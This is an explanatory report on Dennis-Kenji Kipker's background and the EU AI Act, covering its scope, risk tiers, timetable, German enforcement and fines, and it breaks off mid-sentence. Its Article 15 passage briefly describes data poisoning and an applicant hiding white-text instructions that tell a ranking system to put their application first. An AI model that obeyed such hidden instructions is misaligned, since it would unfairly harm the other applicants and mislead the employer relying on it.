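# Dennis-Kenji Kipker on the EU AI Act: scope, risk tiers and enforcement

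## Who is Dennis-Kenji Kipker, and what law is he commenting on?

Dennis-Kenji Kipker, born in 1987, is a German legal scholar who works on IT security law, the rules that require companies and public bodies to protect their computer systems and data. He directs the cyberintelligence.institute in Frankfurt, advises the German government and the European Commission on cybersecurity, and writes on digital subjects for German newspapers and the public broadcaster ZDF. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, known in German as the KI-Verordnung, or KI-VO. Its requirements for riskier AI systems include cybersecurity, which falls within Kipker's field.

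### Career and roles

Kipker trained as a lawyer at the University of Bremen, earning a diploma in 2011 and a doctorate in 2015, according to Riga Graduate School of Law's list of visiting lecturers, *Viesprofesori un vieslektori*. From 2011 he worked at the university's Institute for Information, Health and Medical Law, first as an assistant, according to the Library of Congress catalogue, and later as managing director of research. His book *Informationelle Freiheit und staatliche Sicherheit* ("Informational Freedom and State Security") came out in 2016.

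Kipker's profiles differ slightly on his title and training. London Speaker Bureau's *Prof. Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker*, which mentions a 2025 award and so must date from that year or later, lists him as honorary professor of IT security law at Hochschule Bremen since 2021. This is a university of applied sciences, separate from the university where he took his degrees, and German institutions generally give the honorary title to people whose main job is elsewhere. *Prof. Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker*, the profile from the law firm reuschlaw, shortens the title to "professor". The speaker bureau also describes him as a computer scientist who studied both law and computer science, but both degrees in the Riga list are in law.

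That main job is the cyberintelligence.institute, which he founded. An undated profile, *Prof. Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker*, lists it as a GmbH, a private limited company. IoT Use Case's business directory entry, *cyberintelligence.institute*, places it between industry, science, NGOs and start-ups. In *Are Employees Thinking Before Sending Sensitive Company Data to LLMs?*, an interview with Pandagle (2025) for the technology site TechNadu, Kipker described it as a "transformation institute" that runs projects with its funding partners. So it is closer to a think tank with paying partners than to a university department.

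Kipker's standing among lawyers rests on reference works. He edits the *Rechtshandbuch Cybersecurity*, a legal handbook whose second edition appeared in 2023. That year he also published a commentary on information security law with Philipp Reusch and Steve Ritter. In German legal practice, a commentary explains a statute section by section, and courts and lawyers rely heavily on it. He is also an editor of the *International Cybersecurity Law Review*, a Springer journal. The 2023 editions of the two books came out before the AI Act's text was final, so neither can analyse the law as adopted.

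Kipker holds several public or semi-public posts. reuschlaw lists him as legal adviser to CERT@VDE, an IT security response team attached to Germany's association of electrical engineers. It also lists him as a board member of the European Academy for Freedom of Information and Data Protection in Berlin and head of a working group on digitisation at the German Informatics Society. According to the analyst firm KuppingerCole, he also belongs to an expert group on the space sector at the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity authority, and has sat since 2024 on the digital advisory board of gematik, the agency responsible for the country's digital health network.

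His business roles matter more for weighing what he says about regulation. He is "of counsel" at reuschlaw, meaning an outside expert the firm draws on rather than a partner. The firm says his current projects include preparing international companies for new EU cybersecurity rules. The Riga list names him as executive director of Certavo, a compliance-management company in Bremen, but the profiles that mention the Frankfurt institute omit Certavo, and he may have given up the post. He also sits on the advisory board of NordVPN, a Lithuanian seller of encrypted internet connections. An undated KuppingerCole conference page, *Prof. Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker*, lists the NordVPN role, and TechNadu introduced him in May 2025 as a board adviser to Nord Security, the company behind NordVPN. London Speaker Bureau mentions further positions, including supervisory board seats, at companies it does not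 name.

Law firms and compliance consultants earn more when EU digital law gets more complicated, and when Kipker tells companies to take compliance seriously, he is recommending a service that reuschlaw sells. Similarly, in the TechNadu interview he gives "secure and encrypted communication" as an example of products that protect IT systems better. The advice is sound, but this is also Nord Security's line of business. These commercial interests don't make any particular claim of his wrong.

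### What he has published on the AI Act

A search under Kipker's name found no article, interview or talk by him about the AI Act at beck-aktuell (a legal news service), on the blog of its publisher C.H. Beck, or at ZDF. The search did not cover the law journals MMR and ZD, the technology site heise, Tagesspiegel Background, Deutschlandfunk, the Berlin academy or the Informatics Society, any of which may carry pieces by him. His handbook and commentary are for sale and are not free to read.

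Two items from spring 2025 are closely related to the subject. Kipker gave a talk on new challenges for IT security on 3 April 2025. In the closing slides, Kipker (2025) urges companies to treat resilience against cyberattacks as a business priority, build security into products from the start, and see regional supply as an opportunity. He adds that quality "made in Europe" costs money.

The other is the TechNadu interview of 14 May 2025, which deals with AI at work but never mentions the AI Act. In it, Kipker complains that users trust AI too much, both in what they type in and in what they accept as output. He says he has often seen employees enter business secrets into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without knowing that the material might later appear in the model's output to someone else. He thinks companies have to train their staff and write and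 enforce clear rules for using AI. He says many already use it extensively and "have not established any governance processes".

Kipker did not cite Article 4 of the AI Act, though it was clearly relevant. As adopted in 2024, the article required companies that build or use AI to make sure their staff understood it well enough, and this duty had applied since February 2025. The interview was short and aimed at a general audience, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thinks of the provision. But because of it, nobody can fairly quote the interview as his opinion of the Act.

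Asked about cybersecurity regulation around the world, Kipker said that EU legislation is largely uniform but that member states enforce it with varying intensity, and that smaller countries have less capacity. He added that governments elsewhere are adapting their laws to the European model, partly to make exports to the EU easier. Both remarks concern cybersecurity law, so applying them to the AI Act would be a guess.

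His lecture topics also suggest that security law is his main subject and AI law a related one. Premium Speakers' *Dennis-Kenji Kipker* lists the opportunities and risks of AI and quantum computing for businesses, along with digital sovereignty and data protection. Neither that list nor London Speaker Bureau's mentions the AI Act.

### What kind of law the AI Act is

The Act is a regulation, the form of EU law that binds companies and people directly in every member state, whereas a directive sets a goal that each national parliament must write into its own law. Kipker's field includes both NIS-2, a directive on the security of important companies and public bodies, and the Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation on the security of products with digital components. National authorities do much of the enforcing even when the law is a regulation.

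Lawyers who want to understand the Act quickly tend to start from product safety. Rohrßen (2024), in *KI & CE*, presents it as product safety law for artificial intelligence. The "CE" in the title refers to the mark on toys, chargers and medical devices sold in Europe. In outline, the law behind the mark sets general requirements, and standards bodies turn them into technical specifications. A manufacturer that follows the relevant standards may presume that its product complies. It then assesses the product, in some cases with an outside testing body, keeps the documentation, declares that the product conforms and attaches the mark. Authorities can check products afterwards and order bad ones off the market.

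The AI Act applies this procedure to high-risk systems, which are allowed on the market only if they meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Act also bans a few uses and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. Most AI systems fall into the lowest of the four risk levels that the European Commission describes, where the Act adds no binding requirements for the system itself.

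Zankl's *KI-VO* reproduces the opening of the law, which cites two articles of the EU's founding treaties as its basis: Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the single market, and Article 16, on the protection of personal data. The law's full title lists the older laws it amends, most of which concern machines: aircraft, tractors, motorcycles, cars, ship equipment and trains. The Act still fits imperfectly with product safety, because it aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and it is harder to test in a laboratory whether recruitment software treats applicants fairly than whether a brake works.

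A company's duties depend on its role. The *provider* (in German *Anbieter*) develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The *deployer* (*Betreiber*) uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it to hire cashiers, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is neither. Most of the heavy obligations fall on the provider, but a deployer can take them on by putting its own name on a high-risk system or changing it substantially. The companies Kipker described to TechNadu, whose staff paste secrets into language models, would mostly count as deployers.

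Other laws, including data protection law, continue to apply alongside the Act. The Bundestag's *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), a briefing by the German parliament's research staff, stresses that the Act does not regulate AI exhaustively.

### From proposal to law, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act changed a good deal on its way through the institutions, so a comment from 2021 may concern rules that never became law. The European Commission published its draft, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates*, on 21 April 2021. Officials in the Council, where the national governments sit, filed it under cybersecurity, data protection, policing and the internal market, among other headings. In *Die EU als Trendsetter weltweiter KI-Regulierung*, Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann compared the draft to the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, and considered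 it unique in the world as an attempt to regulate a new technology while it was still developing.

The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022. It narrowed the definition of an AI system, excluded national security and defence, and left detailed rules for general-purpose AI to a later act. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before, too late to have much effect on the Council's text.

It had a large effect on Parliament's version. The amendments of 14 June 2023 added duties for the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which products like ChatGPT run. The original draft had tied obligations mainly to a system's purpose, which was a poor fit for models that could be used for almost anything. By August, the law firm Taylor Wessing had worked the amendments into a single German text, *Konsolidierte Fassung der KI-Verordnung (EP-Vorschlag)* (2023). A German commentator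 writing that summer could be discussing the Commission's, the Council's or Parliament's version.

Parliament, Council and Commission then settled their differences in a trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the three agree on the final text of an EU law. They reached a deal in December 2023. Verch notes in *Anspruchsvolle Regeln für vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* that the Commission had debated the law's design with the member states and Parliament for a long time.

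Observers still feared that Germany, France and Italy, which had argued in November for leaving foundation models largely to self-regulation, might block the compromise. According to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), those fears ended when the member states' ambassadors in Brussels backed it on 2 February 2024. Parliament approved the text on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Wedel, *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für KI in der EU*, 2024). Language corrections followed in April, and the Council approved the text on 21 May. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024.

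The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to apply later, in stages. The next day Basic Thinking (2024), a German technology site, complained that much of the media coverage was superficial or speculative, when a lot about the Act was still unclear. In *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*, Bergt (2026) reported for the newspaper taz that further parts of the Act began to apply in August 2026, but that lawmakers had already postponed some of the important ones.

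## What does he say about the systems the Act covers and how it ranks their risks?

Kipker has no known comment on the articles that define, exempt or rank AI systems. *Verzeichnis der Veröffentlichungen* (Kipker, 2022) lists his essays and books up to 7 September 2022, more than sixteen months after the Commission published its draft, and none of the titles refers to the draft. He had written about several things that the Act now regulates, including facial recognition in public places, predictive policing and the security of digital products. Most of these pieces are older than the draft. They show which problems interested him but not what he thinks of the law.

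### What counts as an AI system

The 2021 draft defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique listed in an annex and could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a third group of statistical, search and optimisation methods. The third group caused problems because a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales uses a statistical method, and so counted as AI on a literal reading.

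Article 3(1), as adopted in 2024, has no such list. It covers a "machine-based system" that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but need not, so one that stops learning before release still counts. The word "infers" is important because, according to recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, the definition should leave out systems that only execute rules written by people.

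The Act leaves open how much inference a system needs to count as AI. Kipker had already dealt with open-ended legal terms in a 2016 essay, *Unbestimmte Rechtsbegriffe* ("Indeterminate Legal Terms"), and in a talk about such terms in IT security law the following year. In February 2025, the Commission tried to clarify the inference requirement in guidelines that do not bind the courts. It excluded basic data processing, simple forecasts such as averages, and classical heuristics of the kind that older chess programs use.

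It also named linear and logistic regression in its passage on excluded optimisation methods. This is awkward because banks have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. A bank and its supervisor could read that passage in opposite ways. The final definition is narrower than the draft's, but it still includes some ordinary statistical methods and excludes others.

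Article 2 applies the Act to providers who sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. It exempts research, private use and, most controversially, military and national security uses.

The wording of that last exemption changed late in the negotiations. Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* published the changes the Council demanded in the December 2023 trilogue. In that document, the exemption covered systems used exclusively for "military or defence purposes", and a separate sentence protected the member states' powers over national security. Article 2(3) of the final law keeps that sentence and also adds "national security" to the exemption itself, so the member states got broader wording than they had asked for in that document. Private contractors can also rely on the exemption, because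 it applies whatever type of entity does the work.

The word "exclusively" is the main limit on this exemption. If an intelligence service passes its image-analysis software to an ordinary police force for criminal investigations, the Act applies to the police's use. While the software stays with the intelligence service, only national law and other safeguards restrict its use. Kipker wrote his doctoral thesis on state surveillance technology, so his opinion would be more useful on this exemption than on the others.

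### From banned practices to unregulated tools

In his talk on academic freedom, *Der AI Act und die Wissenschaftsfreiheit*, Schöbel (2025) divided the Act's rules into one track for AI systems and another for general-purpose models. The track for AI systems starts with the bans in Article 5, followed by high-risk systems (Article 6 onwards), transparency duties (Article 50) and low-risk systems, for which he listed only the staff-training duty in Article 4.

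Article 5 bans, among other things, manipulation that causes significant harm, the exploitation of people's age or disability, social scoring, and the untargeted collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases. Policing was the hardest part to negotiate. Parliament wanted more bans, and the Council wanted more exceptions. Comparing the document that Henning published with the final law shows what each side got.

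| Practice | Council's demand, December 2023 | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Using biometric data to sort people by race, religion, politics or sexual orientation | Ban, except where the trait has a direct link to a specific crime or threat | Ban without that exception, though police may label or filter biometric data |
| Predicting crime by individuals | Ban on investigating someone solely because of a prediction, without reasonable suspicion | Ban on predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits |
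| Inferring emotions | Ban only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions | The same |
| Live facial recognition by police in urgent cases | Police must request approval within 48 hours | Police must request approval within 24 hours |
| Searching recorded footage for a face | High-risk use, with notice to the authorities | High-risk use; a targeted search for a suspect or convict generally needs approval |

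Parliament did better than the Council on most of these points, but not on emotion recognition. For recorded footage, the first reports of the deal mentioned serious crimes, but the adopted text requires only "a criminal offence".

Kipker commented on live facial recognition long before the AI Act. On 1 August 2017 he gave the radio station Deutschlandfunk an interview about the trial at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station. Two weeks later he published a blog post on automated video surveillance, and its title, "Big Brother 2.0 oder 1984 reloaded", suggests he was critical of the technology.

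The Act partly addresses such criticism. Police may use live recognition in public places only to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in an annex. A court or independent authority has to approve each use. The member state must also have passed a law allowing the practice, and without one, the ban there is complete. The Council had included computer crime, the offence closest to Kipker's field, in its list of serious crimes, but the final annex omits it. Police therefore cannot use live recognition to find a suspected hacker unless the case also involves a listed crime such as sabotage.

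Precobs, the subject of his 2015 essay, is a harder case for the Act. German police used this software to predict where burglaries would happen, not who would commit them. Article 5 bans only certain predictions about individuals, so the ban would not cover Precobs. The high-risk list probably would not either, since the police uses there also concern individuals.

High-risk systems are legal but carry most of the Act's duties. For the European AI Office's *Ziele des AI Acts im Bereich der Hochrisiko-KI-Systeme*, a set of slides, the deciding factor is the system's intended purpose. Article 6 provides two routes into the category. Annex I lists product laws, such as the one on medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists uses in eight areas:

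- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024), a German expert network on AI, describes standalone systems in the listed categories as high-risk "in principle". The qualification is needed because Article 6(3) exempts some of them.

The program that ranks applicants for cashier jobs at a supermarket chain falls within point 4 of Annex III, which covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Its provider may look to Article 6(3), under which a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a human has already completed, detect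 patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepare for an assessment.

A system that ranks applicants stays in the high-risk category even if the provider argues that the ranking merely prepares for the recruiter's decision. The last sentence of Article 6(3) keeps any system that profiles people in that category, and ranking applicants is profiling. The term comes from data protection law and means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict performance at work.

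A program that only sorts applications into folders by job reference number would probably qualify for the exemption. Its provider would still have to record the reasons and, under the 2024 text, register the system in an EU database. A tool that summarises each application in five lines and omits details it rates as unimportant is more open to dispute, because the summary could count as preparation or as already influencing the choice. Article 6(5) requires the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples, which is a sensible response to the vagueness, but the provider still makes the first judgement.

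Once the ranking program counts as high-risk, the provider has to manage its risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design it so that a human can oversee it. The European Commission justifies such rules partly on the grounds that many algorithms are opaque, which can make existing law harder to enforce. For recruitment software, the provider assesses its own compliance, with no outside testing body. The supermarket chain, as deployer, must assign competent people to oversee the program and tell applicants that it is using it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed and Parliament voted on in June 2026, postponed them.

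In the May 2025 interview with Pandagle, Kipker said that users trust AI output too readily. Article 14 calls this tendency "automation bias" and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it and override the result. A recruiter who accepts the top ten names without looking further shows this bias. But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and most of the office chatbots Kipker seems to have had in mind are not in that category.

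A single feature can change the classification. If the vendor adds software that judges applicants' emotions in video interviews, the addition falls under Article 5's workplace ban, which the Commission reads as extending to recruitment. A chatbot that only answers applicants' questions about opening hours falls under Article 50, which requires its provider to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Article 50 also requires providers of image, sound, video and text generators to mark the output in a machine-readable way, and deployers to disclose deepfakes. Bergt chose the watermarking of AI images as the headline for the rules due in August 2026. The Act adds hardly any obligations for spam filters, video games and most other software.

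### General-purpose models

A ranking program may well run on a language model that another company built. The 2021 draft tied duties to a system's purpose and had no special rules for such a model. The firm that turned the model into recruitment software would have carried the high-risk duties alone, even though it couldn't see how the developer had trained the model.

According to Henning, the negotiators apparently settled the matter at the first of their two December 2023 meetings, despite resistance from France, Germany and Italy, and spent the second on police powers. Schwartmann and Köhler wrote about the result in *GPAI-Modelle und das erste KI-Gesetz der Welt*, after what they called a marathon of almost three days. They wanted people to remain at the centre of the law and users to be able to understand how an AI works.

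Article 53 gives users little of that information. The provider must write technical documentation, but it goes to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The provider must also give a second set of information to companies that build the model into their own products, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The public gets only a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

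The summary is relevant to Kipker's warning that business secrets typed into a language model might reappear in someone else's answer. The Commission's template for it, published in July 2025, has a section on data from users, so a company can find out whether a provider trains on what customers type, though not whether a particular secret is in the model. Article 53 does not forbid training on this data. In the interview, Kipker recommends clear rules for staff, which address a risk that the rules for models mostly do not cover.

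Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which Article 51 ties to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, a model is presumed under the article to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

Engineers often estimate the number as

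C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations and stays just below the line. With 120 billion parameters and the same text, it needs about 1.08 × 10^25 and crosses it.

A model's dangers don't change between those two figures. Compute is a rough proxy, because developers can make a smaller model more capable with better data or by training it on a larger model's answers. The best defence of the threshold is that a developer can estimate its compute before training begins, and an authority can check the figure afterwards without agreeing with anyone on what the model can do. The presumption can also be corrected. A provider may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may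 designate a smaller model on other criteria or change the threshold as technology advances.

Article 55 requires the providers of these models to test them, including with simulated attacks, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents. They must also provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" is vague, but the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 partly clarifies it by setting out measures against the theft of a model's parameters by outsiders or company staff. The AI Office supervises compliance with Article 55.

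### Cybersecurity, Kipker's own field

Kipker had written about security and AI before the draft Act existed. In 2020 he and Sven Müller published a chapter on technical and organisational measures in a legal handbook on AI and machine learning, and a conference paper on AI in data security.

Article 15 now covers the security of high-risk systems. They must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Besides ordinary hacking, the article lists attacks specific to AI. In *data poisoning*, the attacker manipulates the training data. For example, someone could teach the ranking program to mark down a school's graduates by adding thousands of fake personnel files that link the school to poor performance. In *model poisoning*, the attacker does similar damage through a ready-made component that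 the provider takes from elsewhere.

Other attacks come after training. Some feed the model an input designed to make it fail. For example, an applicant might hide white text on a white page with instructions to rank their application first. Article 15 also lists confidentiality attacks, in which someone extracts information from the model. These are close to Kipker's worry about business secrets, but again, Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems.

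The article requires measures against these attacks "where appropriate", and the solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. The law doesn't specify how much poisoned data a program has to withstand. In Europe, technical standards usually supply such details. The Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for specifications on AI cybersecurity, and under Article 40, systems that meet harmonised standards are presumed to comply. The weakness of this method is that providers don't have that certainty until the standard exists. Kipker knows the method well. In 2017 he took part in "IT-Sicherheit durch Normung und Recht" ("IT Security through Standardisation and Law"), a workshop with German standards organisations.

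The same ranking program may also be subject to the Cyber Resilience Act, the law on the security of digital products. Kipker was writing about that law before the Commission proposed it, with a note on the public consultation and a longer article in 2022. He stated in the title of a 2019 essay that the relationship between EU product law and the Cybersecurity Act, an earlier law on security certificates, needed clarifying.

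For AI, lawmakers did clarify how the security rules fit together. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential security requirements also meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, if its declaration of conformity shows the necessary level of protection. The provider must still prove accuracy and robustness separately. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, the risk assessment should also consider data poisoning and similar attacks, so a provider cannot satisfy Article 15 with good passwords and prompt updates alone.

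As a rule, the provider follows the AI Act's assessment procedure, which for recruitment software is a self-assessment. But if the product is also on the Cyber Resilience Act's lists of important or critical products, as identity management software is, that law's stricter procedure can apply to the security requirements. A vendor that offers its ranking program purely as an online service will usually fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers only products, and so has to show directly that it complies with Article 15.

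## What does he say about deadlines, supervision and penalties?

Kipker has no known comments on the AI Act's deadlines, authorities or fines. He has spoken about putting the Act into practice, but only in general terms, in *Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker explains why European AI regulation falls short*, an interview from KuppingerCole's Cyberevolution conference in December 2024 for The Paypers, a payments industry news site. He touched on the Act's risk levels and said that many countries were watching the EU, and that "whether we succeed or fail in implementing these measures will set an example".

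### The timetable and its postponement

Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces Article 113 as adopted in 2024, with four dates on which parts of the Act would begin to apply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the dates for high-risk systems and kept most of the others.

| What applies | As adopted in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
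|---|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5, staff training in Article 4 | 2 February 2025 | Same date for the original bans; two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, rules on authorities, most fines | 2 August 2025 | Same |
| Transparency duties, fines for model providers | 2 August 2026 | Same, with extra time for some older systems |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
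| High-risk products in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The bans came first because a company can stop a practice without waiting for a technical standard. But the chapter on penalties took effect six months later, so between February and August 2025 a company could break a ban without risking a fine under the Act. Providers of general-purpose models had a longer grace period, since their duties began in August 2025 but the Commission could fine them only from August 2026.

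The postponement became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The high-risk rules for recruitment, credit scoring and the other Annex III uses would have started six days later. Until the last weeks, a careful company had to prepare for a deadline that it could reasonably expect to be postponed.

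The Commission originally proposed a more flexible timetable. It tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other compliance tools, with a latest start date of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The amended *Article 113* keeps those dates but removes the possibility of an earlier start, so companies now know exactly when the rules will apply.

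The vendor of the program that ranks job applicants therefore gets sixteen more months, and possibly longer, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Each month of delay increases the number of older systems that can stay outside the rules, possibly for years, which seems a more serious problem than the delay itself.

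Other transitional deadlines are tighter. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which takes its text from the EU's official database, providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text and were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the systems' output. Two new bans took effect on the same day, one on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and the other on AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

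Kipker gave the Paypers interview eleven months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and he has no known comment on the postponement. In the interview, he said that complying with the Act should be the top concern of banks and other financial institutions. For credit scoring, most of the duties he told them to prepare for are now due three years after he spoke. He also urged companies to adopt an AI policy before they start using AI. That advice applies whatever the Act's deadlines, because an employee can paste customer data into a chatbot at any time.

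### Who supervises whom

Article 70 requires every member state to name at least one *market surveillance authority* and at least one *notifying authority*. The market surveillance authority checks AI systems and can act against those that break the rules. The notifying authority approves and monitors the outside bodies that test some AI systems before sale. One agency may do both jobs. The authorities must work independently and without bias, and have enough money and qualified staff. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name them.

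The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, test a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, withdraw the model. The Commission then decides on any fine. Central supervision suits these models because a handful of companies sell the same model in all member states, and 27 national authorities would otherwise repeat each other's work.

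NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* reports that the Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive competence over certain AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Office may therefore supervise a chatbot inside a big social network, while a national authority supervises recruitment software from a small vendor.

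The way the AI Act divides supervision could allow the same uneven national enforcement that Kipker had noticed in EU cybersecurity law. National authorities handle most of the supervision in recruitment, education and credit scoring, which directly affect far more people than the training of a frontier model does.

### How Germany chose its authority

Germany had no authority in place at the deadline. The governing coalition had collapsed in November 2024, and the new government took office in May 2025, less than three months before the deadline. Çelebi (2025) reported in *Germany unprepared as EU AI Act enters enforcement phase* that consumer organisations and Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, pressed the government to name an authority quickly. Fuchs wanted the data protection authorities to be among those named.

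The dispute over who should do the job had already lasted more than a year. In 2024 the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities claimed the role, while experts at a hearing tended to favour the Bundesnetzagentur, according to heise online's *AI regulation*. The Bundesnetzagentur, or Federal Network Agency, regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways.

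Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024), a foundation that works on social policy, compared several existing agencies for the supervisory role because building a new one would take too long. It ruled out the competition authority and the BSI, the federal cybersecurity authority, judging that neither had the independence the Act requires. Kipker sits in one of the BSI's expert groups, but he has no known position on which authority Germany should have chosen.

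The data protection authorities had a good case for supervising one area, high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration and justice. Article 74 gives that role to them or to another body with the same guarantees of independence. They have long experience in protecting individuals from the state, whereas the Bundesnetzagentur has mostly regulated companies. But they are split between a federal commissioner and separate authorities in all sixteen German states, so a company that sells the same software across the country might get different interpretations of the same rule.

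BMDS (2025), the new federal ministry for digital affairs, favoured the Bundesnetzagentur in its draft law of 11 September. It planned an independent chamber inside the agency for sensitive areas, as Simmons & Simmons' *Germany's Implementation Act for the EU AI Act* describes. The ministry argued that data protection authorities lacked experience with product regulation. Data protection officials replied that the plan would weaken the protection of fundamental rights and that most other member states gave authorities like theirs a larger role. They also warned that the Commission might take Germany to court over the plan.

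Academic reactions to the ministry's draft were more favourable to the Bundesnetzagentur, with reservations. In the Science Media Center's press briefing *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, the law professor Philipp Hacker approved of the attempt to give companies a "one-stop shop" for bans, high-risk systems and transparency, but saw Article 74 as an obstacle in the sensitive areas. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* welcomed the use of an existing independent agency, since Article 70 requires independence.

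The cabinet approved a revised bill on 11 February 2026. *Germany's AI Implementation Act* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026) notes that the main changes concerned the list of authorities and the rules on fines. The Bundesnetzagentur remained the central authority. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reached the Bundestag on 9 March, and a committee heard experts two weeks later. In a statement for that hearing, Kilian (2026) supported the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur from a business perspective, arguing that effective enforcement needs equally close supervision nationwide.

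The Bundestag debated the bill on 11 June, as announced in Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and passed it that day. Bitkom, the digital industry association, welcomed the decision in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) because companies would finally know who was responsible for what. Pappelbaum's *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026) reports that an attempt to send the bill to mediation failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. The Bundesrat gave its consent on 10 July.

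The law, known as the KI-MIG, came into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline. According to Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the agency supervises AI in radio equipment and in sensitive areas such as worker management, critical infrastructure and education. BaFin, the financial regulator, remains responsible for the financial sector, and the states' media authorities remain responsible for the media. The federal states may hand their own supervisory powers to the agency.

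So the vendor of the ranking program deals with the Bundesnetzagentur, and a bank that uses AI to approve loans deals with BaFin, which it already knows. The Institut für Europäische Politik's *The AI Act in Germany* (2026) describes this limit on centralisation as deliberate. This arrangement is probably the most practical one, because BaFin understands lending better than a telecoms regulator could within a few years. However, two authorities may interpret the same article differently, and the Bundesnetzagentur has a coordination centre that is meant to prevent this.

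An applicant who suspects that an employer has analysed their emotions in a video interview can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which passes the complaint on if another authority is responsible. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* explains that under the KI-MIG the authorities can inspect premises and, where appropriate, demand remote access to the AI system. Remote access is useful because the only evidence of a breach may be in software on a server far from the employer's office.

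### How high the fines can go

Article 99 sets the upper limits for fines by national authorities. The 2021 draft set the highest limit at €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and negotiators raised it during the trilogue to €35 million or 7%, as the German law firm GÖRG (2023) reported that December. This limit applies to banned practices. Fines for breaching most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency, can reach €15 million or 3%, and fines for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information can reach €7.5 million or 1%.

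For a large company, the higher of the two figures counts. If T is its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, the limit for a banned practice is

F = max(€35 million, 0.07 × T)

The percentage overtakes the fixed sum at a turnover of €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the rule is reversed and the lower figure counts:

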